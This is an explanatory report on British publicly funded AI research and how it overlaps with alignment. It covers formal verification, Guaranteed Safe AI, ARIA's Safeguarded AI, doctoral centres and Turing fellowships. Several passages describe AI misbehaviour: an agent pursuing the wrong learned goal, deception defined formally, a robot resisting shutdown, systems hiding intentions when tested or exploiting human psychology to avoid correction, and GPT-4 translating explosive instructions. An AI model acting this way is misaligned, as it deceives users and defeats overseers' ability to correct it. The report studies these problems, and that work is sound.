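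Even with a perfect specification, training may produce a system with a different goal, which is the concern behind the work on mesa-optimisers. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. They had rewarded it for reaching the coin, but it had learned to go right. Synthesis does not produce this kind of error, because it derives the controller directly from the formula. Abeywickrama and colleagues do not discuss this problem, and it is where their subject differs most clearly from alignment.

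#### The 45 references

None of the 45 works that Abeywickrama and colleagues cite comes from the alignment literature. Most are about robotics, software engineering, psychology or regulation. The closest to alignment are the study of the COVID-19 software and a paper on underspecification, in which machine learning systems that do equally well in development behave differently in use. The list leaves out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had discussed badly specified objectives six years earlier, and Victoria Krakovna's collection of specification-gaming cases.

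The article's reference list is short for the many fields it covers, so its omissions are weak evidence. Mohammad Reza Mousavi co-wrote both the article and the Node's account of beneficiality, and he plainly knew the *Trustworthy AI* chapter, yet the article does not cite that either. Still, the missing citations suggest that the article's authors reached their ninth problem through software engineering, while alignment researchers reached a similar one through machine learning. In that case, the two fields would overlap in subject but not in people.

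It was possible to draw on both the verification and alignment literatures, as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder separate from UKRI, later did in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. The document led to ARIA's own programme on verification, and its sources include surveys of automated verification and writing on alignment strategy from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

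### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, seventeen researchers proposed extending formal guarantees to very capable AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, included Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who both feared catastrophe from advanced AI, and specialists in verification such as Alessandro Abate at Oxford. They wanted every such system to come with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
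- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts a limit on the chance that it does not.

The world model, specification and verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal correspond to the drone's model, its water rule and the check of 160 situations. The proposal differs mainly in ambition. It ranks specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7, which would completely encode everything people might want in every context. The drone's water rule is at level 3, for hand-written rules about limited properties. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and a formal proof is at 9 or above. A proof of the kind the Node worked on is therefore close to the top of the verification scale but less than halfway up the specification scale. Alignment is mostly about the upper half of the specification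 scale.

The proposal also avoids a difficulty that Elizabeth Black had acknowledged for STAI, that nobody can verify a large learned system. The verifier can check each output, such as a plan or a piece of software, before anyone acts on it, without examining the neural network. An output that fails the check is rejected, even if the system that produced it was trying to deceive its users. A system gains nothing by recognising when it is being tested, because every output faces the same check.

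This only works if the model and the specification are good enough. The risk from a faulty model grows with the length of the task. If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the guarantee holds in the real world with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in 10,000. For a ten-minute drone flight with one step a second, n is 600 and the guarantee is about 94%. For a task of 10,000 steps, it is only 37%. A system that works unsupervised for weeks would need a far more accurate model.

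People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours for each person and checking the specification against all of them. This brings back the warehouse problem. If the model lets people do anything, someone in it can put any sentence a chatbot writes to harmful use, so no chatbot can meet the specification. If the model rules some behaviour out, it relies on assumptions about what people won't do, which are much more likely to be wrong than assumptions about walls.

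Specifying harm is no easier. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice requires a very detailed model of the world, since the same advice can help one person and hurt another. If the rule instead prohibits only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, someone has to be able to read its beliefs. Any simpler measure used in place of harm may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it, just as the boat's points stopped tracking its progress in the race.

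One approach, from Russell's work, does not specify the machine's goal in advance. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine play a game with a shared reward that only the person knows. The machine does well only by learning from the person, so it has a reason to accept correction. Engineers could then try to show that the machine is "provably beneficial" to the person. This defines benefit mathematically, but people's preferences are still hard to learn because even unlimited data about someone's behaviour usually fits more than one account of what they want.

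*Guaranteed Safe AI* was a research proposal. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by an international group of researchers, concluded that current methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. The group thought proof more promising for software that AI writes and for the measures that contain an AI system. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives specification and verification their own headings in a chapter on "trustworthy, secure and reliable systems". TAS used the same vocabulary, and the 2026 report also covers the risk of losing control of AI.

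### Objections from practice

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the most detailed critiques, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its landing software was free of certain faults. The proofs did not cover the parachute, the dust or a defective transistor. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

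He also objects that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for twenty minutes. He adds that even with a perfect proof about a DNA-making machine, a buyer could not easily confirm that their machine is the one the proof describes, and that the user of a chatbot on a distant server could not confirm this at all.

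Supporters replied that Dickson had set too high a standard. One commenter pointed out that building a machine that refuses to make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. Martinez Suñe added that the proposal does not depend on a zero failure rate, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argued that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. They also thought that if an AI system could carry out a complicated plan to take control, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.

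That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the proposal needs a model of the world that people can inspect, and a capable system's model might be accurate but encoded in a neural network that nobody can read. The reply about narrow rules is much stronger, but it is also a partial concession. Preventing a machine from making listed pathogens is very useful but does not advance alignment, because the rule would be just as valuable if only careless or malicious people ever used the machine.

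In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, one critic called it "risible" to expect specifications of any safety property that matters. The same critic approved of run-time monitoring, but thought it would be pointless if anyone truly had a guarantee. The drone example suggests monitoring would still be needed, since a guarantee holds only while its assumptions, such as those about the wind, hold. A harder question from the comments is how to specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Nobody in the exchange came close to writing such a specification, and a very capable system that wanted to avoid correction would have good reason to exploit human psychology.

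### ARIA's change of course

ARIA tried to put the idea into practice with Safeguarded AI, a programme that started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. Its budget was £59 million, about twenty times that of the Verifiability Node. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would check a powerful AI system's outputs against a specification, and to demonstrate it in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. It also planned to persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers. Bengio was the programme's scientific director, and ARIA intended to give one organisation £18 million for the machine learning.

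In November 2025, ARIA cancelled part of its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof, and dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was meant to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots, on the hypothesis that companies might not release the riskiest AI openly, but events proved this hypothesis false.

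Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and finish at the end of 2027. By December 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was accepting proposals from teams that would use AI to write critical software with machine-checked proofs of its security. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and hired specialists test each result by trying to attack the software.

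The new aim is closer to what the Verifiability Node and the Security Node had been doing. There is good evidence that it can work, because attackers in an earlier American programme failed to break formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter. Secure software could also help contain a misaligned AI system by making it harder for the system to break into other computers. But containing such a system is a different task from aligning its goals with people's, and the newer programme's leaders had given up, at least for now, on the part of the plan that came nearest to a general solution.

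### What cheap proofs change

For decades, few engineers used formal verification, mainly because the proofs took so much work. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took roughly twenty person-years. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the researchers Dickson had criticised replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and that this would "open the floodgates" for safety. The forecast about theorems was right, and if anything too modest. By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

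Engineers can trust these proofs without trusting the AI that writes them, because a small, well-understood program checks each step. As Dalrymple told ARIA, this also makes proof harder to cheat at than testing. Software that only has to pass tests can include special cases for those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

An AI system can still cheat by exploiting gaps in the specification, however. Suppose somebody asks for a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker will correctly accept the short proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Programmers know about this omission because sorting is an old problem, but nobody has a comparable list of omissions for a task like running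 a company's deliveries well.

Ammann writes that as proof takes less effort, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so these are what people most need to understand and check. The work of writing the specification also limits how much effort easier proofs can save. If it takes a tenth of the effort in a project and proof takes the rest, easier proofs can cut the total by at most 90%.

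AI may help with specifications too. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to suggest specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates conflict. Before the delivery company launched its software, it could ask an AI system for ways to score well while serving customers badly, and neglecting some streets would probably be among the first suggestions. Dickson doubted that AI would help as much with modelling and specification as with proof. The evidence so far supports him, because proofs can be checked automatically, while a person still has to decide whether a specification matches what people meant.

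A company that relies on AI to find loopholes also has to trust it to report them, because the proof checker can catch a false proof but not a loophole that the AI leaves off its list. Ammann lists this kind of dependence among her programme's open questions: how much people can gain from using AI in verification still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

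## The doctoral centres and the students who worked on alignment

The clearest link between the British programmes and alignment research came from a few PhD students in London. Two of them, Francis Rhys Ward and Matt MacDermott, had UKRI-funded places at the doctoral centre in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI) and wrote with a Google DeepMind researcher about how to tell what an AI system intends. Most of the thousand or so students in the scheme worked on other topics.

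### The sixteen centres

The Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs) were to train their students over eight years. UKRI counted more than 300 partner organisations, including the NHS, AstraZeneca, Rolls-Royce and Google. UKRI's £100 million works out at about £100,000 per student, and money from partners and universities doubles that.

| Subject | Where the centres were |
|---|---|
| Medicine and biology | University College London, Imperial, Leeds, Edinburgh |
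| Environment | Exeter, Cambridge |
| Language and speech | Edinburgh, Sheffield |
| Music | Queen Mary University of London |
| General AI methods and computing | University College London, Swansea |
| Electronic devices | Southampton |
| AI that interacts with people | Glasgow, Bristol |
| Safety, trust or accountability | King's College London with Imperial (STAI), Bath |

EPSRC also funded AI doctorates outside the sixteen centres, notably at Oxford's centre for Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems, which opened in 2014. Students at the sixteen centres were therefore only some of the publicly funded PhD students who could have taken up alignment.

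The University of Bath's centre in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI) planned to recruit at least 60 students from engineering, social science and policy as well as AI, according to the university's *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable, responsible and transparent AI* (2019). ART-AI's *Our Students* lists 61 students in the cohorts from 2019 to 2023. Two of them have alignment in their project titles. Jack McKinlay, who joined in 2021, worked on value alignment for "opaque agents" by estimating preferences. Owen Parsons, who joined in 2023, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. A third title includes "ethically-aligned", but that project was about screening for malaria with a microscope.

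Among the other Bath students, Jack E. Saunders worked on collision avoidance for delivery drones, Deborah Morgan compared schemes in which regulators let companies try out AI under supervision, and Syeda Gulnoor Zahra studied the auditing of algorithms. Many others applied AI to other subjects, such as sleep, prosthetic limbs and chemical reactions.

Bristol's centre, in Interactive AI, was to train at least 50 researchers over five cohorts (the University of Bristol's *University awarded an additional Centre for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence*). One of the six students in the University of Bristol's *2019 Cohort* is Gavin Leech, who argued in 2020 that academics contribute far more to AI safety than the usual headcounts suggest. His Effective Altruism Forum profile listed ways to do AI safety among the subjects he wanted to discuss. Because he was in the cohort, UKRI probably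 paid for his doctorate, which would mean the scheme supported someone with a serious interest in alignment even though the centre's name did not mention safety.

### What STAI offered its students

Francesca Toni, an Imperial computer scientist and one of STAI's co-directors, advertised at least 12 funded places a year for the next four years (*At least 12 PhD studentships available*, 2020). Each place covered four years of fees, a tax-free stipend of around £17,000 a year, and a budget for conferences and extra training. Foreign students could apply, but there was little money for them. The centre listed 11 students in the first cohort, which started in 2019, and 10 in the third. The fifth had 20, according to the STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023).

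An early King's College London leaflet, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, defines an AI system as safe when "we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", and as trusted if the average user can have confidence in it and its decisions. Under this definition, a system that fooled most of its users might count as trusted. Elizabeth Black, who later became the centre's director, used stricter definitions, under which users' confidence has to be well placed.

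The leaflet also leaves open whether "correctness" means matching the written specification or matching what people really want. A student could therefore work on safety, as the centre defined it, by proving that a system met its specification or by asking whether the specification was any good. STAI had students who did each.

The STAI CDT mainly used symbolic AI, and its *PhD programme* gives much the same reasons for this as Black does. The choice was also practical, because King's and Imperial already had well-known researchers in logic and verification, automated planning, and computational argumentation, in which programs weigh arguments for and against a claim. Buck Shlegeris had worried that academic supervisors knew little about long-term alignment. STAI's supervisors could teach students a great deal about logic, but this was not closely related to the learned systems that most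 worried alignment researchers.

The training covered symbolic methods, responsible research, and the philosophy and ethics of AI. Students also did a group project with companies, took part in a hackathon, and learned to speak to the public and think like entrepreneurs. The companies had helped to design these activities and the rest of the training. The programme page's list of typical activities doesn't include alignment.

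The students who cared about alignment valued the centre's community. In the STAI CDT's *Francis Rhys Ward*, Ward praised it and the freedom his supervisors gave him to follow his own technical interests. MacDermott told the STAI CDT that he had joined partly because the community focused on the subfield that interested him. The centre seems to have helped them mostly with funding, supervision and a community.

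### Counting the alignment projects

Each student wrote a short description of their work for the centre's website. Sorting the 21 students in the STAI CDT lists for 2019 and 2021 by these descriptions gives a rough idea of what they studied. Students count as having worked on alignment only if they said so in their descriptions.

| Main subject | Students | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI decisions | 6 | Logical rules that mimic a neural network |
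| Proof and testing | 4 | Verifying neural networks |
| Alignment | 3 | Jazon Szabo, Alex Jackson, Matt MacDermott |
| Other | 8 | Swarms, biased data, robots that learn from their users |

The count is three out of 21, or one in seven. A looser rule would add Henrik Åslund and Luke Thorburn, making five. Åslund used verification to study how a learning system can try new actions without doing damage. This is called safe exploration, and it was one of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Thorburn wanted to align social media feeds with the interests of society, and drew on computational social choice, a subject that Critch rated highly.

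Either figure could be too low, because students' interests changed and a few sentences cannot cover four years' work. Nandi Schoots, for example, falls under "other" because her description mentions philosophy, psychology and how people reason. But according to the STAI CDT's *News*, she presented a paper on the safety properties of inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples, at an AI safety workshop in February 2021. Schoots belonged to the 2019 cohort, so STAI very probably funded her.

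The three students in the alignment row were not all doing the same kind of research. Jazon Szabo asked how AI agents could reason about values as people do, especially in groups of agents whose behaviour is subject to norms (STAI CDT, *Jazon Szabo*). He came to the subject through an undergraduate project in machine ethics. Alex Jackson worked on the problem that people are inconsistent about their values, and described his interests as being in symbolic AI rather than machine learning (STAI CDT, *Alex Jackson*). Both were studying the part of the alignment problem that concerns what a machine ought to value, but their approach would be harder to apply to a large neural network.

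MacDermott's description is the closest of the three to the alignment community's usual concerns. He worked on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He wanted to create agents that act according to people's values even when those values are "somewhat messy".

### Ward, MacDermott and the Causal Incentives Working Group

Ward is not in the count because he joined STAI in 2020. He had been working on the risks of AGI since 2019, according to MATS's *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)*, so the centre did not introduce him to the subject. Early in his doctorate he held a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit, where he studied the incentives AI agents may have to manipulate people and one another. In the Future of Life Institute's *Francis Rhys Ward*, he called himself an effective altruist and a "long-termist", meaning that he gave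 great weight to the distant future, and said he wanted to reduce existential risk. He might well have done the same research without STAI, but he was an alignment researcher by almost any definition, and British public money supported him throughout his doctorate.

Ward and MacDermott both published with the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members use causal diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind is an author of 18 of the 20 papers on the group's list, which runs to 2024. Ward, MacDermott or both are authors of five, all from 2023 or later. The group belonged to the alignment community, since it wants a good future after AGI and recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the book that started the field.

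Michael Wooldridge co-wrote four of the group's papers, on games and on software for drawing the diagrams. He has doubts about an AI takeover but wrote with people who took the possibility very seriously, because they shared his interest in the mathematics of how agents affect one another.

MacDermott's research in the group started from the question of how to tell whether an AI system is pursuing a goal at all, which matters to people who fear that it will pursue the wrong one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and Belardinelli, 2024) bases its measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to treat something as having a goal when doing so helps to predict what it does. Francesco Belardinelli supervised MacDermott and co-directed STAI.

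A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how the measure works. Each day parcels are waiting at one of two landing pads, chosen at random, and a drone that can see them flies to one of the pads. An observer with no theory about the drone gives each pad a 50% chance. Suppose the drone goes to the parcels with probability p. The best prediction based on the theory that it wants parcels also gives that pad a chance of p, and the improvement over guessing, in bits, is

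p log₂(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / 0.5)

If the drone always goes to the parcels, p is 1 and the score is 1 bit. If it goes there three times out of four, the score is only about 0.19 bits, and if it chooses at random, the score is zero.

The measure depends on which goal the observer proposes. Delivery software could score highly for "raise the number on the screen" and poorly for "serve every customer", and an engineer who compared the two scores would have reason to worry. MacDermott and his colleagues also extended the measure to cases where nobody knows the goal beforehand.

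### What a spy intends

Ward's thesis was about deception. With Everitt, Belardinelli and Toni, he published *Honesty Is the Best Policy* at NeurIPS in 2023. The paper formally defines deception and illustrates the definition with experiments on language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning. Deceiving someone ordinarily means giving them a false belief on purpose, so a definition of deception also needs an account of purpose. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops that account in more detail.

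Machine learning researchers often avoid saying that a system intends anything, because it is unclear what this would mean. The problem arises for learned systems but not for symbolic programs like those of Fisher and Dennis. Ward and colleagues proposed a counterfactual definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome.

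In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get it. But he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and π′ another policy it could have followed. The agent intended the outcomes Y in a set of situations w if, for some π′,

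expected score of π ≤ expected score of π′ with Y guaranteed in w

and if no smaller set of outcomes or situations would be enough. "Guaranteed" means fixed at whatever π would have produced.

Ward and colleagues apply this to a spy in an enemy navy who sends submarines signals about minefields. The numbers here are invented. The mines are equally likely to lie to the east or the west, the spy knows which, and the submarine goes wherever the spy's message tells it. The spy scores 1 if the submarine reaches the mines and 0 otherwise. The spy expects to score 1 by always naming the direction of the mines. The alternative is to always name the safe direction.

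| What is guaranteed | Expected score if the spy names the safe direction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The submarine goes east when the mines are to the east | 0.5 |
| The submarine goes to the mines in both cases | 1 |

Only the last guarantee makes the alternative as good as the spy's actual policy, and both halves of it are needed. The spy therefore intended the submarine to go east when the mines were in the east and west when they were in the west.

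The same calculation can be done with the captain's belief about which way is safe instead of the submarine's movements. If the captain were certain to believe that the mined route was safe, the submarine would take it regardless of the message, and naming the safe direction would again score 1. The spy therefore also intended the false belief, which means he deceived the captain.

If one message in five gets lost and the captain then picks a direction at random, the spy's expected score falls to 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Guaranteeing the outcome when the message arrives is enough to make the alternative equally good. If the captain never receives the message and sails into the mines by chance, the spy is pleased but did not intentionally cause it. Under an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, such a lucky result could count as intended, even though the spy had no influence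 over it.

The definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot that fetches coffee may have to acquire the beans, work the machine, and stop people from switching it off before it finishes. If it succeeds, it intended each of these steps, because it would have skipped any that were certain to happen anyway. Resisting shutdown for the sake of an ordinary goal is a central worry in Bostrom's argument, and Ward and colleagues gave it a precise form.

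They also proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes leads from its decision to the outcome and from there to its score. Everitt and other members of the group had already found the same condition for an agent's incentive to control part of its surroundings. An engineer can check a diagram for such chains before building anything. If complaints had no effect on the delivery software's score, for instance, the software could not intend to reduce them. This approach partly shares STAI's interest in explicit models, but here the model describes the system and its surroundings from the outside, so the system itself can be a neural network.

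#### Tests on a video game and GPT-4

Using the formula requires knowing what the agent believes and how it scores outcomes, which people rarely know for a real AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore added a version based on behaviour, which tests whether the system acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They proved that the two versions agree if the system makes the best possible choice after every such change and alters its behaviour only when it has something to gain.

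They applied the behavioural version to Lauro Langosco and colleagues' coin game. Even with the coin right in front of it, the system carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been going there to get the coin. A system trained with coins in many different places did change its route, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to get emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. On the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help, because it changed its advice once help was certain.

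In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and continued when the user mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys.

One awkward result was that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggested two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend the harm. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the extra sentence shifted it from being helpful towards being harmless.

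The same doubt applies to the other conversations, because a sentence in a prompt can do more than guarantee an outcome. News of an ambulance also implies that somebody has taken the symptoms seriously, which might be enough to change GPT-4's advice. The researchers tested only a few conversations and judged for themselves whether an answer had changed in meaning, so the tests illustrate the definition but don't show how reliable it is. A system that recognised the test could also hide its intentions by giving the same answer both times.

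The paper is much stronger evidence of overlap. It addresses a core alignment problem, one of its authors worked at DeepMind, and two others, Belardinelli and Toni, had helped to run STAI. Ward and MacDermott acknowledge UKRI's support through the centre by grant number. They also thank Åslund and an AGI safety reading group at Imperial, so some people at the college besides the paper's authors were interested in the subject.

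### Where the students went

Ward stayed in the field after his doctorate. By 2026 he was research director of Arrow, a new AI safety non-profit in London. MATS lists Redwood Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, among his earlier employers. He had also worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York, where researchers develop safety arguments for robots and vehicles. Few people have moved between alignment and reliability research as often, and his career alone is not evidence that such moves were common.

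Richard Willis, another STAI student, was due to start a postdoctoral role in June 2025 on an AI safety project about whether groups of AI agents cooperate. The AI Security Institute was funding the project as one of 20 in a public grants programme, according to the STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025).

Some students worked with government and policy organisations while still at the centre. Mackenzie Jorgensen, who studied fairness, spent six months at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised ministers. Anna Gausen helped write a report for the Alan Turing Institute on the security risks of generative AI. These students had learned about AI's effects on society, as STAI intended, but had not specialised in alignment.

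### The centres funded in 2023

On the eve of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, UKRI awarded £117 million to 12 new centres at 16 universities in its next round of funding, and partners added £110 million in cash or in kind. York won a centre in Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems, Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh won one for dependable robots, and Edinburgh won another for responsible and trustworthy language processing. Neither King's nor Bath was among the 16 universities.

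The University of York's *UKRI AI SAINTS CDT* describes York's centre as the country's first PhD programme wholly dedicated to the safety of AI. STAI recruited its first students five years before York, so the claim depends on the word "wholly", and perhaps on treating trust as a separate subject. The York centre's title suggests a focus on assurance for robots and vehicles that change after release, which is closer to the TAS programme's work than to Ward's.

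Meanwhile, STAI's own students moved closer to alignment research. Jack Contro began working on detecting deception and manipulation by AI, although in the STAI CDT's *Jack Contro* he worries mainly about people who would use such systems for money or power. In a later cohort, Nathalie Kirch was working on mechanistic interpretability in language models. Basak Kocaoglu was using mathematical logic, the centre's original speciality, to look for the loopholes that lead to specification gaming.

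## What the Turing AI Fellows were funded to study

The Turing AI Fellowships went to people who already had research careers, mainly to keep them in Britain or bring them there. According to UKRI's *Turing Artificial Intelligence World-Leading Researcher Fellowships* (2021), the government promised in the 2018 Budget to spend up to £50 million on this. The final amount was £46 million. By the end of 2021, 25 researchers had won fellowships, five of whom had proposed to work mainly on making machine learning more reliable or trustworthy.

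### Three rounds of awards

The Alan Turing Institute ran the first round in 2019. Newcastle University's briefing for applicants, *Turing AI Fellowships* (2019), mentions three to five posts for professors and mid-career researchers, and "a broad view of AI" that included mathematics, statistics, computing and engineering. EPSRC ran the other two rounds for UKRI.

| Round | Fellows | Public money | Average per fellow |
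|---|---|---|---|
| Turing AI Fellows, 2019 | 5 | £8.5m | £1.7m |
| Acceleration Fellows (mid-career), 2020 | 15 | £22.3m | £1.5m |
| World-Leading Researcher Fellows, 2021 | 5 | £18m | £3.6m |

The figure for 2020 includes £2.3 million that UKRI added from a mathematics programme, because some of the proposals were largely mathematical. Partners had promised the acceleration fellows more than £10 million in cash or in kind. For the 2021 fellows, 39 partners offered £15.7 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Global leaders named as Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows*, but they spread it very unevenly. Samuel Kaski's project at Manchester attracted £6.4 million and Michael Wooldridge's at Oxford £60,000. (Oxford announced its two winners on 30 July 2021, as the University of Oxford's *Two Oxford University professors appointed first Turing Artificial Intelligence Research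 Fellows* (2021) shows. The government dates the awards to October, the latest month in which they could start.)

The second and third rounds aimed to recruit and keep talent. According to the *Turing AI Fellowships Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants already in Britain had to explain how a fellowship would keep them there, and most of the research had to tackle problems of method or theory in AI. Fellows could keep a job in industry, and Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge remained a senior director at Google.

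UKRI wanted "significant novelty in the development of AI technologies", so by Gavin Leech's formula the scheme was primarily for capabilities research. But UKRI also expected the 2021 fellows, like the acceleration fellows, to consider ethics, robustness, fairness, security, auditability and resilience.

### The 25 projects by subject

| Main subject | Fellows | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and trustworthy machine learning | 5 | Gal, Ghahramani, Torr, Tyukin, Weller |
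| Science and engineering | 5 | Damoulas, Dodwell, Hernández-Lobato, Hurtado, Scaife |
| Language | 4 | Dalton, He, Lapata, Liakata |
| Learning methods and systems | 4 | Lawrence, Lehre, Montana, Nemeth |
| Health | 3 | Coyle, Faisal, Yau |
| People working with AI | 3 | Kaski, Santos-Rodriguez, Stein |
| Large simulations | 1 | Wooldridge |

Only the five fellows in the first row and Wooldridge have project titles that mention safety, robustness or trustworthiness. In Wooldridge's title, "robust" describes agent-based models, which simulate a market or a supply chain as many separate decision-making programs. He wanted to make these models easier to check against reality. The project still has some bearing on AI risk, because his team had used such models to study "flash crashes", sudden collapses in financial markets. Flash crashes happen in real interacting systems of the kind that worried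 Critch and Krueger.

Kaski's project, "Human-AI Research Teams", came closer to the alignment problem than most of those in the first row, though its title doesn't suggest a connection to safety. A chemist who uses AI to design a drug has to specify the goal exactly, but usually can't, because it only becomes clear as the work goes on. The University of Oxford explains that if the specification is imperfect, the system will "very cleverly produce results we do not want". Kaski proposed tools to help people reach their goals without a complete specification at the start. Stuart Russell took a cooperative approach for the same reason, but he was also worried about machines that people could no longer correct, whereas a chemist can throw away a bad molecule. Kaski received £4.4 million, the largest of the five awards in 2021.

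Raul Santos-Rodriguez at Bristol planned to develop ways for people to shape what an AI system does through feedback, and to measure the effect of that feedback. His examples came from intensive care, but companies now also train chatbots on human feedback.

Several other fellows worked on reliability under titles that do not mention it. The UK government lists "uncertainty calibration" among the research areas of Anna Scaife, a radio astronomer. Tim Dodwell at Exeter combined simulations with physical tests to give engineers more confidence in deciding whether an aircraft is safe to fly. Neil Lawrence at Cambridge planned to monitor the performance and fairness of AI systems in use.

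The sums awarded to the 2021 fellows are public. Ghahramani received £2.6 million and Philip Torr £3 million. If Yarin Gal, Ivan Tyukin and Adrian Weller each received the average for their round, the fellowships in the first row of the table cost about £10 million, a little over a fifth of the total. Adding Kaski and Santos-Rodriguez brings the share to about a third, though neither figure is an estimate of spending on alignment.

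None of the published accounts of the 25 projects mentions AI escaping human control. The UK government's *£20 million boost for world class AI research could transform cancer treatment* presented the 2020 awards mostly as good for health and productivity. UKRI praised Yulan He's work on language for bringing people "closer to human-like AI", where an alignment researcher might have asked how to keep such a system safe.

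### Measuring uncertainty, from eye scans to chatbots

A neural network used to detect disease in eye scans gives an answer for every picture, even one unlike anything in its training data. Gal, at Oxford, studies how to attach a measure of uncertainty to each answer. One method is to run the same picture through the network several times, switching off different random parts each time, and see how much the answers vary. He and Ghahramani had shown, before either held a fellowship, that this approximates a proper statistical calculation.

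For his fellowship, Gal proposed public challenges based on real uses of AI, in which researchers would compete to build safer tools (University of Oxford, *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow*). His group then built one for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 35,126 American scans. They assumed that a doctor would examine the scans a network was least certain about, and measured how well the network did on the rest. The work closely fits Gal's proposal, but the acknowledgements credit EPSRC without naming the fellowship.

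The score below is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen eye with sight-threatening disease above a randomly chosen eye without it, so guessing would give 50%. The results are for the switching-off method.

| Scans the doctor takes | American scans | Indian scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| Half | 95.3% | 87.4% |
| 70% | 97.4% | 65.3% |

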